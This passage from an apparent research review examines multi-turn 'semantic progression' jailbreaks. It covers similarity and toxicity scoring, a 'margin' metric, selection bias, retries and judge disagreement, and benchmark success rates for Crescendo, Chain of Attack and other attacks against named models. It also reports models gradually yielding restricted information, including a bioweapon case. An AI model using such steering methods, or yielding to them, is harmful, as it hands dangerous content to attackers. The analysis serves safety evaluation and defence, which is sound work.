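For semantic-progression attacks, a better replacement is a classifier that checks text against a written policy. Llama Guard, an early example, took the policy as part of its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, does the same but also reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* explains that traditional classifiers need retraining when the rules change, while these models can apply a new policy immediately. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says the models also show their reasoning, so a researcher can see why a reply got its verdict.

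This suits the bomb-making example well. A policy can prohibit usable instructions for building a weapon in any tone, and permit news reports, history and quoted threats. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects, new kinds of harm and cases with few training examples, provided speed isn't the priority. A Wikimedia engineer tested the smaller of the two models with short requests and measured an average delay of about one second. Perspective typically responded in a tenth of that time. gpt-oss-safeguard is a good choice for researchers scoring saved conversations, because the delay matters little there. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is better suited to stopping output as a model writes it, since it works segment by segment.

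Discourse, which makes forum software, found that Detoxify's toxicity-scoring models worked well for strict communities but flagged too many posts in relaxed ones. It planned to replace them with a more general AI triage tool.

Hartmann and colleagues warn that a written policy leaves whoever writes the prompt to decide what counts as harm, and that people rarely keep track of prompt versions. Two laboratories could run the same classifier on the same conversation and get different verdicts because one policy permits general explanations and the other doesn't. A published harm score therefore needs to include the full policy text and the exact model version. Accuracy on long conversations needs separate tests, because the classifier may misapply even a clear policy after twenty turns.

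## What do the scores look like over a conversation?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues plotted similarity and toxicity round by round for 100 attack conversations in four heatmaps, which are grids where each cell's colour represents a score. Two show how close the user's messages and the model's replies came to the target request, and two show how toxic those messages and replies were.

Similarity rose on both sides, in most conversations from between 0.3 and 0.5 at the start to about 0.6 to 0.8 in later rounds. Toxicity stayed low in the early rounds of most conversations. In some of these, toxicity then climbed, often as similarity rose, and reached close to 0.8 or higher in late replies. The rest apparently stayed mild in tone to the end.

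Most of these conversations were probably on the target's subject from the first message. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) scored random pairs of prompts from a mixture of safe and unsafe ones. The average was 0.185 with supervised SimCSE and 0.187 with unsupervised SimCSE. Both are lower than Wang and colleagues' figure for random sentences, so the baseline depends on the texts as well as the encoder. With a baseline of 0.185, a conversation that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 goes from 26% to 63% of the way between "unrelated" and "identical".

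The twelve example conversations that Yang and colleagues plotted have the same general shape, with some dips. They also found that toxicity rose along with similarity over the rounds in the opening sets of messages that a language model wrote for their attack, so "low toxicity" is a matter of degree. They allowed at most five rounds per conversation, and most successes came within about three, which leaves very few points to judge a trend from.

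### One conversation in five rounds

The five-round example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues shows the two series side by side. The descriptions of the replies here show only how general each one was.

| Round | Content of the reply | Similarity to target | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Historical background | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Broad categories, in the abstract | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Narrower, still without usable detail | 0.46 | 0.12 |
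| 4 | High-level overview | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Restricted technical information | 0.82 | 0.80 |

This conversation is tidier than most of the 100. Its score starts at 0.18, the level expected for two random prompts, and ends slightly above the usual range, so it rises more than most.

The important change comes between rounds 4 and 5, when the model goes from giving an overview to giving information it should have withheld. On the similarity curve, this step looks only a little larger than the harmless steps before it. The toxicity score jumps by 0.62, but GPT-4 assigned that score, and it probably reflects how dangerous the content is more than its tone.

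### Combining the scores into a margin

To follow a model's safety behaviour through a conversation, Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine three of the scores into a number they call the margin:

Margin(t) = 1 − Tox(rₜ) − ½ [SEM(O, qₜ) + S(t)]

Tox(rₜ) is the toxicity of the reply, and the brackets contain the similarity scores of the message and the reply. A lower margin is supposed to mean that the model's safety boundary has weakened. The formula doesn't include the toxicity of the user's message.

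The five-round example has only one similarity score per round, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't specify whether it belongs to the message or the reply. If the message and reply had the same similarity score, and the toxicity score is the reply's, the margin is 1 − 0.03 − 0.18 = 0.79 in round 1, then falls to 0.63, 0.42, 0.21 and −0.62 in rounds 2 to 5.

The margin drops by 0.58 between rounds 1 and 4. Similarity accounts for 0.43 of that, about three quarters, so the early drop mostly reflects the conversation getting closer to the subject. Between rounds 4 and 5 the margin drops by another 0.83, and toxicity accounts for 0.62 of that. If a tool that measures only rudeness had given the last reply a toxicity score of 0.03, the final margin would have been 0.15, only slightly below its value in round 4.

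A harmless conversation can therefore have a very low margin. Suppose an expert asks a detailed safety question, and both the question and the answer score 0.8 for similarity and 0.03 for toxicity. The margin is 1 − 0.03 − 0.8 = 0.17, lower than in round 4 of the attack.

A similarity of 0.8 is realistic for a harmless message. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a few words, then kept the safe version closest to the original. With supervised SimCSE, these averaged 0.732 on a scale where random pairs score 0, or about 0.78 as an ordinary cosine. At the same low toxicity, a message and reply at 0.78 would have a margin of 0.19. Unsupervised SimCSE gives a cosine of about 0.74 and a margin of 0.23, slightly above round 4's. Most harmless messages would score lower because they aren't close rewrites of harmful prompts, but an expert's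 questions on a dangerous subject could well score that high.

The measure can just as easily understate danger. The bomb-making tutorial from Yang and colleagues had a toxicity score of 0.0079. If the tutorial and the message that prompted it had both scored 0.8 for similarity, the margin would have been 0.19, making the dangerous conversation look marginally safer than the expert's.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the margin a heuristic for following trends within one conversation, not an absolute measure of safety. That is a fair warning against comparing the expert's 0.17 with the attacker's 0.21. But a trend within one conversation can also be misleading, because the expert may also have started with a general question. The margin would then fall steadily from about 0.8 to 0.17 even though nothing was wrong.

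Another difficulty is that the margin can be low in the last round even when the model firmly refuses. To measure the margin, the researchers replayed each set of messages in order, giving the model the earlier messages as history, and then added a round in which the message was the target request itself. A text has a similarity of 1 to itself, so this message takes 0.5 off the margin whatever the model replies. A polite, non-toxic refusal with a similarity of 0.2 to the request gives a margin of 1 − ½(1 + 0.2) = 0.40. If the refusal repeats the request and its similarity rises to 0.7, the margin falls to 0.15.

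### How much of the rise comes from selection

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that, across the attacks they studied, the margin often fell in steps as the history grew. But they chose the messages using a program that scored messages higher when the replies came closer to the target and, to some extent, when the replies were more toxic. The rise in similarity is therefore partly a result of this selection, and the late rise in toxicity may be too.

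Statisticians call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to study and then to draw conclusions about it. In the guide's example, researchers find no overall change in how often a group of neurons fires. They then split the neurons by their initial firing rates, and those with low rates appear to fire more often afterwards.

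Selecting only conversations whose scores rise can produce a convincing upward curve even when the scores have no underlying trend. Suppose the similarity of each reply varies at random around 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Five such scores will rise at every step by chance in about one in 120 conversations. A researcher who ran 12,000 conversations and kept only the ones that always rose would have about 100 of them, with average scores of about 0.33, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.57.

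That example is deliberately extreme. Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't require a rise at every round, and a question closer to the target should usually get a reply closer to the target. The average rise in their heatmaps is somewhat larger than in the example. Their scores very likely contain a real trend, but the heatmaps don't show how much of the rise would remain without the selection.

Yang and colleagues' automated attack has a stricter version of the same problem. It moved to the next turn only after similarity had increased, so a rising curve would be expected from those runs. That rule doesn't explain the rise in their twelve plotted examples, which were designed by hand.

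Zhang, Liu and colleagues replayed the finished messages when they measured the margin, which offers some protection against lucky scores. If a reply scored highly by luck during the search, a new reply to the same message will probably score lower. However, the program still chose those messages because they tended to get replies close to the target. A better test would fix the messages in advance and report every conversation, including those in which the model refused.

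In the same analysis, jailbreaks became more likely after several mild rounds. Part of this follows from the 0.5 rule for labelling jailbreaks. If a conversation starts at 0.4, its first reply can't count as a jailbreak even if it is harmful. The margin also uses that similarity score, so low margins and jailbreaks will tend to occur together whatever the model does. A separate test is more informative about what the earlier rounds contribute. The researchers sent only the final message, and it still succeeded about half the time.

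Evidence is more convincing when it comes from a measure that wasn't used to choose the messages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examines models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and tests how well a linear boundary separates attacks. The separation was weak in early turns and substantially better in middle and late ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack, another method that starts with harmless related topics. The paper suggests that the later messages may express harmful intent more explicitly. This supports the idea that the conversations really change as they go on, though the change may be more in what the user asks than in how cautious the model is.

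### What other conversations look like

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no harmless conversations for comparison, so we can't tell from their curves how an attack differs from a conversation in which a student narrows down an essay topic.

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial comparison of successful and failed attacks on four small open models, averaging the similarity of the replies to the target at each turn. Similarity rose steadily in the successful attacks but not in the failed ones, so a series of attacking messages doesn't automatically produce the rise.

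Failed attacks are a poor substitute for harmless conversations, though. Many fail because the model refuses or the conversation moves off the subject, and either can keep similarity low. The comparison may mainly separate attacks that stayed on the subject from those that didn't. A long, harmless conversation about the same subject could score like a successful attack.

Xiong and colleagues also scored the harmfulness of each reply and found that, in successful attacks, it stayed low until a sharp jump in the last turn. The stopping rule explains much of this jump, which resembles the toxicity jump in the five-round example. Their conversations end as soon as a reply passes the threshold for success, so no earlier reply can have passed it. The gradual rise in similarity doesn't have this problem, because the stopping rule doesn't depend on similarity.

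Conversation length also affects the curves. Xiong and colleagues noticed that the final reply was less similar to the target in longer conversations, which they attribute to the additional content. If conversations end at different turns, the averages at turn 2 and turn 5 also cover different sets of conversations. Plotting a separate curve for each length avoids mixing these effects with the trend.

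Mishra and colleagues built a better control group for a related set of attacks. Their first dataset pairs 600 attack sessions with 600 harmless sessions on matching topics. Because every session also has eight user messages, neither length nor broad subject distinguishes the attacks. The researchers track how far each session has moved from its opening, but describe this distance as a weak indicator that shouldn't trigger a safety response on its own.

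Their sessions are synthetic, and real conversations are less tidy. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) compares attacks with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, after matching the two groups by number of turns. Some of the real conversations discuss safety-relevant subjects harmlessly. The paper also tried 183 synthetic conversations about everyday topics such as cooking and travel, but these made its detector look better than it was. A useful control group for the 100 attack curves would therefore contain real conversations on similarly sensitive subjects.

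Ordinary conversations can also move far from where they started. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations, measured each speaker's distance from the initial context. The distance kept growing in one experimental condition and stayed fairly stable in two others, and users moved more than the model did. Steady movement alone is therefore not evidence of an attack. These results don't show how often harmless conversations approach a harmful request, because distance from the opening doesn't indicate direction.

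### What happens after an openly toxic message

The margin doesn't always keep falling. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that highly toxic messages tended to produce stronger refusals and a rebound in the margin. The number of rounds alone wouldn't predict this rebound, since each additional round should then lower the margin further, however toxic the message.

Because the formula doesn't include the user's toxicity, the margin can rebound only if the reply becomes less toxic or similarity falls. Suppose the margin is 0.21, as in round 4 of the example, and the user then sends an openly toxic message with a similarity of 0.7. If the model's refusal has a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.3, the margin rises to 1 − 0.02 − ½(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.48. If the refusal repeats the request and has a similarity of 0.7, the margin reaches only 0.28. The size of the rebound therefore depends partly on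 how the model words its refusal.

A rebound could also mean only that the model recognised one obviously bad message. To show a lasting effect, a researcher would have to return to mild messages and check whether the model was stricter than before.

In a similar test, Xiong and colleagues took 50 attack conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and inserted an extra message at the start or in the middle, leaving the user's other messages unchanged. When the inserted message was one the model had refused outright elsewhere, the final reply was much less harmful on average than without the insertion. The final reply came after the original messages had resumed, so the effect lasted beyond the refusal. This is stronger evidence than the rebound in the margin, because the researchers changed one message and compared the outcomes. But they tested only one small model, and they chose the inserted messages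 by how the model had responded, so the result concerns harmful requests more than rude wording.

Newer models also seem to resist continued pressure. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three models scored each reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the paper used the median. The attack succeeded in four conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the other eleven, scores varied early, then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds 6 to 10.

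These conversations are a poor test of semantic progression, since the attacking model was trained on single-message attacks and didn't have to start from a harmless subject. But they do show what curves can look like when a researcher reports every conversation, including the failures. During development, Owiredu-Ashley had seen attacking models drift from their assigned goals in long conversations. Some low scores in later rounds could therefore reflect an attacker that had stopped pursuing its goal, as well as a model that kept refusing.

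## How much of the reported success is due to gradual steering?

A multi-turn attack can have a high success rate for reasons other than gradual steering. The attacker may have had many attempts, the judge may have counted harmless replies as successes, or the last message may be worded well enough to succeed on its own. To measure what steering contributes, researchers have to control for all three.

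### What retries can add

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. In general, k attempts with success chance p give

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Ten attempts at 20% give 89%. The attack itself is no better than it was on the first attempt.

Retries also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. Suppose it does so for 5% of harmless replies, and the attack stops at the first flagged reply. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then count as jailbroken on 23% of requests after five attempts, and on 92% after fifty.

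Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much easier than others. If an attack always works on a fifth of requests and never works on the rest, its success rate is 20% however often the attacker tries. Published results fall between this case and full independence. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attacks with two to six user messages each, and reports results from running each script up to ten times. On a small DeepSeek model, the scripts succeeded 26.6% of the time on one try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten, according to a GPT judge. If the attempts were independent, the rates for five and ten tries would be 79% and 95%.

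Writing new messages for each attempt doesn't make the attempts independent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared the messages that automated attackers sent at the same turn in separate runs against the same target. The messages had an average SimCSE similarity of about 0.8, far above the level for unrelated prompts.

A five-turn conversation uses five of the model's replies, which an attacker could instead use for five separate single-message attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of the five will succeed about 67% of the time. A five-turn attack therefore has to succeed more than 67% of the time, rather than 20%, to show that steering adds anything beyond the extra replies.

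### Sending only the last message

The most direct evidence about the earlier turns comes from an ablation in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only the final message of each attack and measured the effect.

| Version of the attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Final message only | 51.5% | 53.3% |
| Full conversation, without refining the messages | 75.1% | 71.6% |
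| Full conversation, refined using only the judge's score | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Removing the conversation history lowered the success rate by 42 to 43 percentage points, more than any other change. The final message still succeeded more than half as often without the history as the full attack did, so the history accounts for at most a little under half of the reported success.

The final message was probably a reworded version of the target request, as in the five-round example, where it rephrased a question the model had refused at the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the plain target requests succeeded across the whole test set, so we can't tell how much of the 51% to 53% success rate comes from careful wording and how much from requests the models would have answered anyway.

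The comparison may also overstate how much the attack needs the earlier turns. The search program chose each final message because it worked at the end of a conversation, and such a message may refer to things said earlier. An attacker who wrote a message to work on its own might do better than 53%.

Another problem is that Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't say how many attempts each version had, although they used the same evaluation setting for all of them. If the final message has a 51.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94.5% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 95.2%. Both figures are almost the same as the full attack's. Real retries would probably help less than this, but a few extra attempts could still produce much of the gap.

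The reported percentages are not all whole numbers, although one verdict on each of the 100 test requests could only give a whole-number percentage. The figures are presumably averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't report how many runs there were or how much their results varied.

The history effect is probably real, since a drop of more than 40 points on two different models is hard to attribute to chance. Its size is much less certain. The experiment also doesn't show which feature of the history helped. To find out, a researcher could put the same final message after an equally long conversation on an unrelated harmless subject. If the message succeeded just as often, gradual steering wouldn't explain the effect.

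The same study also shows that multi-turn attacks aren't always stronger than single-message ones. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside an invented scenario, beat Chain of Attack on four of the five models. On GPT-4, ReNeLLM's success rate was 68.1%, compared with 41.6% for Chain of Attack.

### Five attacks under the same limits

*MT-JailBench* shows more clearly how much attempts and judging contribute. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, using the same model to write the attackers' messages. The attacks were Chain of Attack, Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in other papers) and X-Teaming, in which several models plan and carry out the attack together.

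The limits were the ones already described for Chain of Attack: ten interactions (one message and one reply each) instead of 50, and agreement among three judges instead of the attack's own verdict. Conversations had at most five turns under either budget, so even the smaller one left room for some retries, up to three per turn. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Original settings | Smaller budget | All three judges | Both limits |
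|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, which uses similarity scores to guide the conversation, fell from 129 successes to 18. Most of its apparent advantage came from extra attempts and a lenient judge.

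Crescendo's success rate changed least. It was the lowest under the original settings but the second highest under both limits. X-Teaming lost more than half of its successes but still had the highest rate. With 159 requests, a rate near 20% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the order of the two methods could easily change in another test.

Foot-in-the-Door did nearly as well with the smaller budget as with the larger one, but lost most of its successes under the stricter verdict. ActorBreaker depended more on the budget. Controlling for only one of these factors would therefore give a misleading ranking of the attacks.

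The attacks still work under strict conditions, especially against older models. Under both limits, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o and 63.5% with Llama 3 70B, while Chain of Attack succeeded on 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively.

Chain of Attack lost about three quarters of its successes on GPT-5 when all three judges had to agree, compared with roughly half on the other models. This may be because the instructions for its own judge include an example reply that declines, then offers something on the subject with a legal warning, and count it as a successful attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to offer safer alternatives when it declines, so the judge could count some of GPT-5's safe replies as successes.

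These experiments still don't isolate gradual steering. All five attacks use several turns, and there is no comparison with a single-message attack allowed the same ten interactions. The success rates of 7.6% to 25.2% that remain on GPT-5 under both limits therefore include the effects of good wording and the remaining retries, as well as any effect of steering.

### Stricter judges can also be wrong

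The lowest figure isn't necessarily accurate. All three judges in *MT-JailBench* are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. The attacks also used their own judges while running. If an attack's judge wrongly accepted a reply as harmful, the attack could stop before it got a reply that was, so Chain of Attack's 11.3% may be too low.

Song and colleagues show that the measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on which model judges them. Llama Guard rated 0.6% of attacks on GPT-5 from the existing CoSafe dataset as successful, while GPT-4o-mini rated 51.9% as successful.

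They also compared automated judges with people on a sample of conversations from their own benchmark. For replies from the small DeepSeek model, the GPT judge agreed with people only 13.4% of the time, and every disagreement was over a reply that people considered harmful and the judge passed as safe. Llama Guard agreed 77.2% of the time, but flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

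The GPT judge did much better on replies from GPT-4.1-mini, agreeing with people 91.3% of the time, so a judge that works well for one model can fail on another. Reply style may be part of the reason, since Song and colleagues noticed that the DeepSeek model sometimes mixed disclaimers with harmful advice or switched language partway through.

Newer judges still disagree. For the same DeepSeek model, the benchmark's success rate was 73.5% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 43.9% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

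### One message or several for the same request

Song and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks more directly. They grouped their scripts by number of turns, then used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, to produce single-message attacks for the same harmful requests. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, the largest gain from using six-turn attacks was 44.8%, which probably means percentage points.

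This comparison strongly favours the multi-turn attacks because most of the scripts entered the benchmark only after succeeding in at least 75% of tests across several models and judges. The rest came from older datasets and had passed a looser test of the same kind. Song and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for the single messages.

Picking the categories with the lowest single-message scores is also circular analysis, because some of those scores were probably low by chance.

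A smaller experiment avoids most of this selection. Song and colleagues used their trained models to turn 50 requests unlike those in their collection into multi-turn scripts. They don't report filtering these scripts by success.

| Model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
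| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains range from 3 to 13 points, far below 44.8. Longer conversations did slightly better than shorter ones on two models but worse on Llama. The gains don't come from steering alone, because the single messages were the original requests, while a model trained on successful attacks wrote the multi-turn versions. The sample is also small: with 50 requests, a success rate of 8% is only four successes. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from several turns, but they don't support the claim that each added turn makes an attack stronger.

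### Newer commercial models

Results for larger and more recent models come from two researchers at Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models in a report dated May 2026. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and the researchers ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. These are nine of the results:

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
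|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

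The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%.

These results give developers good reason to run both tests, since a low single-message rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn rate. They are weaker evidence about the effect of gradual steering, because the two tests used different prompts. An attacker with several turns could always begin with the best single message, so more turns shouldn't make an attack less effective. The negative differences for the Nova models most likely mean that the single-message set contained tricks that worked especially well on those models.

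Only some of the multi-turn attacks were gradual. Conley and Chang report five families of strategy, including role-play and attempts to reframe a refused request. The Crescendo family, which is closest to semantic progression, had the lowest average success rate at 20.0%, while role-play had the highest at 29.9%. Gradual steering was therefore not the main reason for the high multi-turn success rates.

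Conley and Chang calculate success per attack, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher than the rates in the table.

Turning reasoning on for Grok lowered the multi-turn success rate by 44.8 points while the rest of the test stayed the same. This is much clearer evidence of the effect of reasoning than the other rows provide of the effect of extra turns.

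One attack's success rate doesn't show how well a model resists attacks in general. Conley and Chang measured a multi-turn success rate of 13.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the same model, Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured 30.8% with Crescendo and 3.1% with X-Teaming, using up to 20 interactions and a single judge.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product may add. The table also doesn't cover newer models released since May, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

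In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story about another Cisco test. The researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations. The result shows that such failures were possible, but not how often they occurred or how many attempts the researchers needed.

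The 88% success rate in the headline matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which covers many kinds of harm. If the figure comes from that result, it isn't a success rate for biological questions or for any of the three chatbots in the story.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair test would use the same target requests, model version, settings and safeguards for every attacker. Each attacker would get the same total number of replies, counting retries, restarts and any practice attempts used to refine the messages. The same judge would assess every reply, not just the last one. People would check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model, and the results would include every request, not only those on which an attack had already worked.

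With those conditions fixed, researchers could compare five versions of each request:

- the target request, stated outright
- the best single message the attacker can find within the budget
- the last message of a gradual conversation, sent alone
- that last message after its original history
- that last message after an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length.

The practical advantage of steering is the difference in success rate between the full gradual conversation and the best single message. Replacing the earlier turns with the same number of unrelated ones would show whether their subject matters or only their number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the last message with and without its history, and Song and colleagues compared single messages with whole conversations, but neither team tested an unrelated history.

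## Why would a model give way late in a conversation?

The last message of a gradual attack succeeded far more often with its history than without it, so something in the earlier turns probably changes how the model responds. Researchers have suggested four explanations:

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern continuation | The model carries on in the manner of its earlier replies, which were all helpful | Replacing those replies with refusals should make a late refusal more likely, even if the user's messages stay the same |
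| Training gap | Safety training included too few long conversations | Training on long conversations should reduce late failures in particular |
| Separate signals | The internal signal that triggers refusal differs from the one that registers harm | The model's internal state should still mark the conversation as harmful when the model complies |
| Lowered vigilance | Repeated mild messages make the model less sensitive to risk | Mild messages should weaken refusals even if they never approach the target request |

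"Registers harm" means only that harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different numbers inside the model. The explanations can overlap. For example, a training gap could make the two signals diverge in long conversations. The evidence is strongest for the training gap and weakest for lowered vigilance.

### Mere exposure and "vigilance"

Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the idea of vigilance from the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. In one experiment, 72 people saw and pronounced invented "Turkish" words up to 25 times each. They then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Chinese-like characters and photographs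 of strangers gave similar results.

Zajonc suggested that a new thing makes people wary, and that the wariness fades when nothing bad follows. He tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises with arousal, so his measure didn't depend on how much people liked the words. As a word was repeated, people's responses to it shrank, levelling off after seven or eight exposures.

Nobody has measured a vigilance variable inside a chat model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues calculated their margin from the similarity and toxicity of the text, so even its rebound after toxic messages describes only the text. Attributing a riskier reply to a drop in vigilance explains nothing if the reply is the only evidence of the drop.

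The comparison with people is also weak because Zajonc repeated exactly the same words, while a semantic progression ends with a request the model hasn't yet seen in the conversation. In the skin-conductance experiment, a word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced as strong a response as the other words had on their first appearance. By analogy, a model should be as likely to refuse a new and more dangerous request late in a conversation as at the start.

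Another difficulty is that further exposures have little effect when the material is already familiar. Zajonc discusses an experiment that found no exposure effect for ordinary English words, and explains that people had already encountered those words perhaps a thousand times. The effect grows with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Ten more exposures raise the base-10 logarithm from 0 to 1.04 after one exposure, but only from 3 to 3.004 after a thousand. A chat model's training text probably already contains the words used in most mild questions many times.

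Zhang, Liu and colleagues also say that early exposure to negative things reinforces aversion, which would match the strictness they saw after toxic messages. But Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that repetition improved people's responses even to things they had disliked at first, unless something unpleasant accompanied every exposure.

The best support for the analogy is *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc, 2000). The researchers flashed Chinese characters at students for five milliseconds each. Some students saw five characters five times each, and others saw 25 different characters once. Those who saw repeated characters reported a better mood, averaging 2.75 against 2.26 on a five-point scale. In a second study with 205 students, repetition also increased liking for new characters and even for unrelated shapes.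 The researchers attributed this to a general state of reduced alertness and tension, which sounds much like lowered vigilance.

However, an attack made of varied messages more closely resembles the experience of the comparison group, students who saw 25 different characters. These students liked new characters slightly more than students who had seen nothing beforehand, so variety within one category may have a small effect of its own. But the study measured mood and liking, which are very different from willingness to break a rule.

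Zhang, Liu and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that artificial neurons and attention, which a model uses to weigh earlier text, have counterparts in human cognition. That resemblance may be a reason to look for similar behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour has the same cause in models and people.

### What a direction inside a model is

The separate-signals explanation is easier to test, because researchers can look inside models whose weights are public. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token.

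To look for a harmfulness signal, researchers collect hidden states for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average each set and subtract:

d = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is a hidden state, and d is a direction in activation space, the space of all possible hidden states. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then d is (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first entry. The score of a new hidden state is its dot product with d. The state (4, 7) scores 16, so it lies further in the harmful direction than (2, 9), which scores 8.

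Researchers often summarise such scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

The stronger experiments change the hidden states and watch what the model does, because a direction can predict a behavior without causing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports such a test. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing one direction from their hidden states made them refuse far less, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

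Refusal probably involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on the model's lack of an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. But adding any of these directions has a similar overall effect, which the paper attributes to a shared core plus features specific to each category.

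*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides causal evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represents the instruction as harmful. In principle, then, a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The experiment used single instructions, so it doesn't show whether this happens in long conversations.

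### The September 2026 geometry study

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Yelyzaveta Husieva and Lauren Alvarez of TELUS Digital looked for the same separation in attack conversations. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), with up to ten turns per conversation.

At each turn, they gave the model one of four versions of the conversation:

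| Context | What the model read | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation so far | The normal case |
| None | Only the current message | Whether the message carries the signal by itself |
| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the original request | Whether a long conversation matters without an attack |
| Compressed | The whole conversation as one user message | Whether the division into turns matters |

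They calculated harmfulness directions by subtraction, using JailbreakBench's matched pairs of requests, so each pair's shared topic should largely cancel out. One direction came from the requests alone, another from the same requests after filler turns, and a third from the last turns of complete conversations. They then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from a different collection, WildJailbreak.

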